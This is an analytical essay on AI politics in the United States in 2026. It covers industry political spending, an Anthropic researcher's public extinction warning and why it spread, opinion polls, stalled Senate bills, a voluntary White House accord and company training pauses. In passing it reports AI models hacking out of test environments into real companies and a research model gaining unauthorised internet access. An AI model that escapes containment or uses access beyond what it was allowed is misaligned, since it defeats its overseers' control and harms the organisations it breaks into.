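A candidate might not want the industry's money because it can give an opponent a reason to talk about AI, as it did in South Carolina. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and made the industry's support a theme of the campaign. The nickname may have mattered less than it seemed to, since Andrews also campaigned on costs, healthcare and the Iran war, and Cygnal found that AI drove only 1% of votes nationally.

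The networks' own advertisements often avoided mentioning AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-funded groups in Texas, with names such as "Defending Our Values", ran spots that never mentioned it. Such advertisements might help elect a useful ally, but they cannot make AI more salient to voters or let the winner claim a mandate on it. This applies equally to groups that want regulation and groups that oppose it.

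The spending may still influence politicians it did not target. Kovacevich thinks much of it is meant to signal that the industry will come after politicians who lead a push for regulation without it, and that those who lead one with Public First will have support. Election results cannot measure this influence because they do not record the bills that legislators quietly drop. Researchers could check whether state legislators who had sponsored AI bills before Bores's defeat sponsored fewer afterwards, relative to the number they sponsored on other subjects.

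Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network, as Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* notes. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost, and the next year Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted. Few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians could please the industry with little risk of losing votes. In 2026 AI-sceptic groups spent more against Brown's opponent, Husted, than against any other candidate, and Brown won. Industry money may have less influence once the public is paying attention, as Baumgartner and Jones's account of policy monopolies would suggest. But Brown's two races are weak evidence for this, because 2024 was a good year for Republicans and 2026 a good one for Democrats.

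## What a researcher's public warning changed in autumn 2026

On September 7, 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly. He believed that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood them but raced ahead because they expected any rival to be less careful.

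Two people still working at Anthropic then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

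Within days Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, had long expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to make it safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

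Researchers had been giving such numbers for years, but Hubinger's estimate was much more pessimistic than the typical answer in surveys of AI researchers. Those surveys had asked about a much longer period or set no time limit.

### Why this post spread

Other researchers had left with similar warnings but reached much smaller audiences. The view counts below come from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), except Coxon's, which comes from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The July 2026 staff letter is a useful fourth case, although it was not a single post.

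| Warning | Views on X | Serving staff agreed publicly | AI models had recently broken into real systems | Most Americans opposed a local data center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not to the same extent | No | No |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Not to the same extent | No | Opinion was turning |
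| Staff letter, July 2026 | – | Yes, more than 1,100 signed | Yes | Yes |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 110 million within a week | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Coxon's post got about 18 times as many views as Leike's and more than 100 times as many as Sharma's, though the counts cover different periods. X can count the same person more than once, so Lichtenberg goes too far in treating the views as 100 million accounts. Seniority does not explain the difference, since Leike had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence.

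The warning may have spread widely because current staff confirmed it. A company can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled, but Hubinger still led the relevant research. According to Axios, the warning became "vastly more explosive" once he backed it. He also wrote weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took his post for either a blunder or marketing. X's hourly view counts would show whether the original post was already spreading widely before he replied.

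Marks cited security incidents from that summer, in which models had "hacked their way out" of test environments and into real companies. Leike and Sharma had no such examples, so their readers had to rely more on a forecast.

Lichtenberg puts the most weight on data centers. Polls and other tracking found that opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. By September, 77% of Americans worried about rising electricity rates. People who already distrusted the industry may have been readier to share a post attacking it. But the only evidence for a link is that the two things happened at about the same time, and someone angry about a power bill may not believe that AI could kill everyone.

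The staff letter counts against all three explanations. Serving staff backed it, it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and most Americans already opposed local data centers, yet it did not cause comparable public alarm. The letter never mentioned extinction, whereas Hubinger gave a number and a deadline in plain words. That difference may explain why his warning caused more alarm, or it may have been luck.

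People judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so each repetition of a claim makes it seem likelier and leads more people to repeat it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an "availability cascade". Luck plays a large part in their theory, and a cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones.

A related idea is the information cascade. Suppose people decide one after another whether a warning is true. Each has a private hint that is right 60% of the time and can see what earlier people decided. If the first two decide it is true, the third should agree even if her own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a million endorsements can rest on two hints. The first two hints are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16, so when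 the first two people agree, the people who follow them are wrong 0.16 ÷ 0.52, or about 31%, of the time.

If this is how the post spread, its huge audience is no evidence that Coxon was right. Hubinger and Marks were probably not copying others, because they had their own inside knowledge. But they worked for the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from two strangers would be.

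A cascade could explain almost any sudden spread, so the theory is hard to refute. The incidents and the anger over data centers help explain why September 2026 differed from May 2024, but not why it differed from July 2026.

### What moved in opinion

If repetition had made extinction seem likelier, polls should have recorded a rise in belief. Pollsters asked a lot of questions about AI that September, but most of the published answers have no matching figure from before the warning:

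| Poll | When | Finding | Change since before the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politico, US | September 13–15 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Not given |
| Economist/YouGov, US | September 18–21 | Risks "very serious" for 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans | Concern rising quickly |
| Quinnipiac, US | Published September 30 | 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Not given |
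| Quinnipiac, US | Published September 30 | 53% expected more harm than good in daily life | Little change since March |
| Reuters/Ipsos, US | Published October 7 | Most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI risks seriously enough | Not given |
| YouGov, Britain | September | Britons worried about AI's impact | Increasing |

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers the clearest comparison. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives had hardly changed in six months. If the March poll, like September's, surveyed roughly 1,200 people, a difference of about 4 points either way could be due to chance, so the polls might have missed a small rise. The question is also a poor test of Coxon's warning, because someone can fear superintelligence without expecting AI to harm them in their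 daily life.

YouGov found concern about AI rising quickly in the United States, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a rise in Britain too. These trends may have begun well before September. For example, the share of American liberals worried about AI ending humanity had been growing since 2023, so greater concern by the autumn does not show that Coxon's post caused the increase.

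Comparing different polls could suggest a rise in concern that didn't happen. In May and June, 27% of voters in *The Argument*'s poll thought extinction from AI likely. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a Politico poll in which 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity and another 20% saw a "significant" risk. Those two groups total 37%, but that figure isn't comparable to the 27%, because a person can call a risk significant while thinking its probability is well below 50%. *The Argument* could get a proper comparison by asking a new sample its original questions.

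Support for stopping AI also depends on which other options a poll offers. Politico's poll offered two positions, and 48% wanted to pause development while 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac's offered four, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who backed a pause in Politico's poll might have chosen a slowdown if that had been an option.

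When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A politician could therefore answer most voters' main worry by talking about criminals and hostile states. Only a minority of the public accepted the "fear marketing" charge. In the Politico poll, 26% thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction were doing it as marketing, and about half thought the leaders believed what they were saying.

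The Reuters/Ipsos poll, summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), also found that most voters wanted new regulations. These findings all measure concern. There is little sign that salience rose as much, since AI still came last among voters' motives in Cygnal's post-election poll.

### Three weeks in Washington

Politicians spoke out quickly. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited colleagues to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Lichtenberg describes Sanders's planned legislation as a pause on AI development. Unlike a ban on superintelligence, a general pause would also stop work on weaker systems, at least for a time.

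In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" development. ControlAI had been briefing parliamentarians there for nearly two years, so some already had a proposal when the news arrived.

On September 12, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and two other company heads, Altman and Elon Musk, took similar positions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had come out in favour of voluntary slowdowns, and perhaps binding rules, the day before Coxon's post. But Nolan reports that on August 28 OpenAI had begun training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the companies' warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington.

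In the Senate, members of both parties were negotiating a bill. Hopes for it rose and fell within a week:

- On September 10, senators were expecting to introduce it as early as the following week, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.
- By September 11, they were again disagreeing about how far it should go, as Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.
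- On September 14, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described the draft. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.
- On September 15, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a bill of their own, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
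- By September 16, the chance to act before the midterms had "essentially shut", in the words of Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. By September 29, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

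During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China reached a small agreement to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which helped them avoid misunderstandings but did not limit either country's weapons. Governments normally plan such visits long in advance, so the researcher's post two weeks earlier is unlikely to have produced the agreement. Trump showed little interest in going further, saying a few days later that he "didn't want to do anything" with China because the United States was ahead.

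### The White House accord

On September 29, 22 days after Coxon's post, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promises "robust internal controls" and an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work. A board committee at each company will then read the reports of internal and external auditors. According to the accord, "over time, it may make sense" to turn these steps into law.

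The accord has no legal penalty, and each company remains responsible for developing its own technology safely. None of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues list would let anyone outside a company delay a model's release. Companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents.

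The reliance on internal controls looked especially awkward that day. As the companies' leaders met Trump, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). When a reporter asked Trump why tech leaders should regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

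There is still a reasonable argument for the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that innovation includes better safety methods. A voluntary agreement is also quick, and companies can revise it as they learn which controls work. Congress had failed to introduce a bipartisan bill in the same three weeks. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei, who had asked for more, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

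The promises could also gain some legal force indirectly. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI company who ignored an auditor's warning might face a similar suit. A state attorney general could argue that a company had deceived the public by breaking its promise, much as California's did in its November suit against OpenAI. Neither kind of suit would do much to prevent a release.

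Another voluntary scheme was already in place. In June Trump had ordered officials to create a framework for the government to review frontier models before release, and on August 4 leading companies agreed to it at the White House. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration kept the framework secret, including which models it covers. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable reviews and unclear standards. Democrats were still asking for answers on October 6 (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Some companies may be facing real scrutiny, but the public cannot tell how strict it is.

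### The bill one senator blocked

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, but Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) explains that this procedure skips the usual debate and fails if any senator objects.

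The bill would have gone much further than the accord. Its terms here come from Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026):

| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the standards | Each company, for its own controls | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Who checks | An outside auditor, reporting to the company's board | The AI Safety Board, with access at least 45 days before release |
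| Reporting of incidents | Not among the steps that Rugaber and colleagues list | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards |

Cruz said on the Senate floor that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said a federal law must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, and he described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China. He also objected to legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". He said he shared the safety concerns and was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

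The complaint about haste is fair. Warner's bill did not yet have a number, and senators would have been creating a powerful new regulator without amendments or a recorded vote. The worry about authority also deserves an answer, since the board would both set standards and inspect models against them. Judges could restrain the board, but they would have to decide within 45 days. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked in reply whether companies heading towards "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

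Overriding state laws could leave developers with weaker duties than they have now. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so a federal law that combined Warner's 30-day limit with the override Cruz wanted would double the time allowed there.

### Was a proposal ready?

In Kingdon's terms, a policy window needs a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will. The problem was unusually visible in September 2026. Models had broken into real companies, well-known researchers were talking about extinction on the news, and large majorities wanted safety standards.

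There were also many proposals. On July 21, nearly seven weeks before Coxon's post, Warner had announced a plan for compulsory government testing, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*. That earlier bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would have required developers to give the National Security Agency their models at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Companies that did not comply would have been fined at least $100,000 for each day their model remained available. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $100,000 is about 0.2% of daily revenue, so the fine would have needed to be much higher to deter it.

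By late September, Warner had moved the main review to a Commerce Department board, more than doubled the notice period and replaced voluntary incident reporting with a legal duty. The Senate negotiators had a different draft, Hawley and Blumenthal had a third bill, and Sanders wanted a ban. No version had enough support in Congress. Hawley, a Republican, also backed compulsory testing before deployment, so the disagreement did not follow party lines exactly. Thom Tillis, another Republican, preferred to start with rules the industry thought it could accept, perhaps backed by certification.

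Political will was the weakest part. Trump opposed regulation, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported a week after Coxon's post, and members wanted to go home to campaign. Cruz's objection was only the first of several veto points that Warner's bill faced:

| Veto point | Who could stop the bill | What happened by September 29 |
| --- | --- | --- |
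| Unanimous consent | Any senator | Cruz objected |
| Senate timetable | Thune, as majority leader | He was working on a different bill |
| Ending debate, which usually takes 60 votes | 41 senators | No vote |
| House timetable | Speaker Johnson | He promised "steady hands" but no legislation |
| The president's signature | Trump, unless two-thirds of both chambers overrode him | He promised never to "stifle" the technology |

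If Cruz had not objected, the bill would have passed the Senate and probably stalled in the House, whose speaker had just praised the companies' own controls. Headlines about one senator blocking AI safety are accurate, but they make his objection look more decisive than it was.

These events somewhat weaken the coordination argument. Researchers, company heads and most of the public all asked for more caution in the same few weeks, but no federal law followed. A defender could reply that the public put little pressure on politicians, because so few people were basing their vote on the issue. That is probably right, but it means that agreement among the three groups is not enough when voters are concerned about the issue but don't vote on it.

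### What followed by December

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The group's report is due around the start of February 2027. Its senior membership could make it influential, but Trump had promised days earlier that the government would not limit AI's development.

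Schatz had wanted Congress to return to the subject after the elections, or sooner if there was a catastrophe. Congress appears not to have passed a law on frontier AI by early December. Warner's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which removes two of the veto points, but Trump can still refuse to sign a bill.

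Companies slowed some of their own work. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It also halted the rollout of a new model on September 28. Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before staff can use a new model.

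Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow a particular incident. On November 30, 12 weeks after Coxon's resignation, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

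In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic would therefore give up 14 to 21 days of pretraining for each day gained. One would expect a small effect when a company's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work both continue.

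That figure measures only how much later the danger arrives. Six weeks of extra security work could matter more than a three-day postponement if it stopped someone from stealing a model or caught a serious flaw. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic did with the time. The modelled effect suggests that a single company cannot slow the field much, which was the staff letter's main point. A joint delay might do more, but the subscribers' antitrust suit shows the legal risk of agreeing to one without the government.

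### How much the warning caused

Several developments that people might credit to Coxon had begun before he posted. Warner's first bill dated from July and the secret review framework from August. OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its training on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The Senate talks almost certainly began before September 7, since a bipartisan bill seemed nearly ready three days later.

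The post probably did more to change what people were willing to say. Cruz's remark, the senators' briefing and the British calls for a treaty all came within days of it. But Amodei's call for a slowdown, new disclosures about OpenAI's agents and two planned share sales also drew attention that month, so some of this might have happened even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

People study Coxon's warning because it spread, but far more warnings went unnoticed. A researcher who is thinking of resigning therefore cannot judge from this one success how likely the next post is to reach anyone. The case also does not show whether Cruz would have let a bill through if there had been more time for hearings, or whether a different president would have signed it.

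Dated drafts would answer some of these questions. Drafts of the accord would show whether the White House was already planning one in August, and whether its terms became stronger or weaker after September 7. Drafts of the Senate bill would show the same for the duty of care and the power to block unsafe models. If the bill already contained those provisions in August, the warning publicized them but was not the reason they were included.
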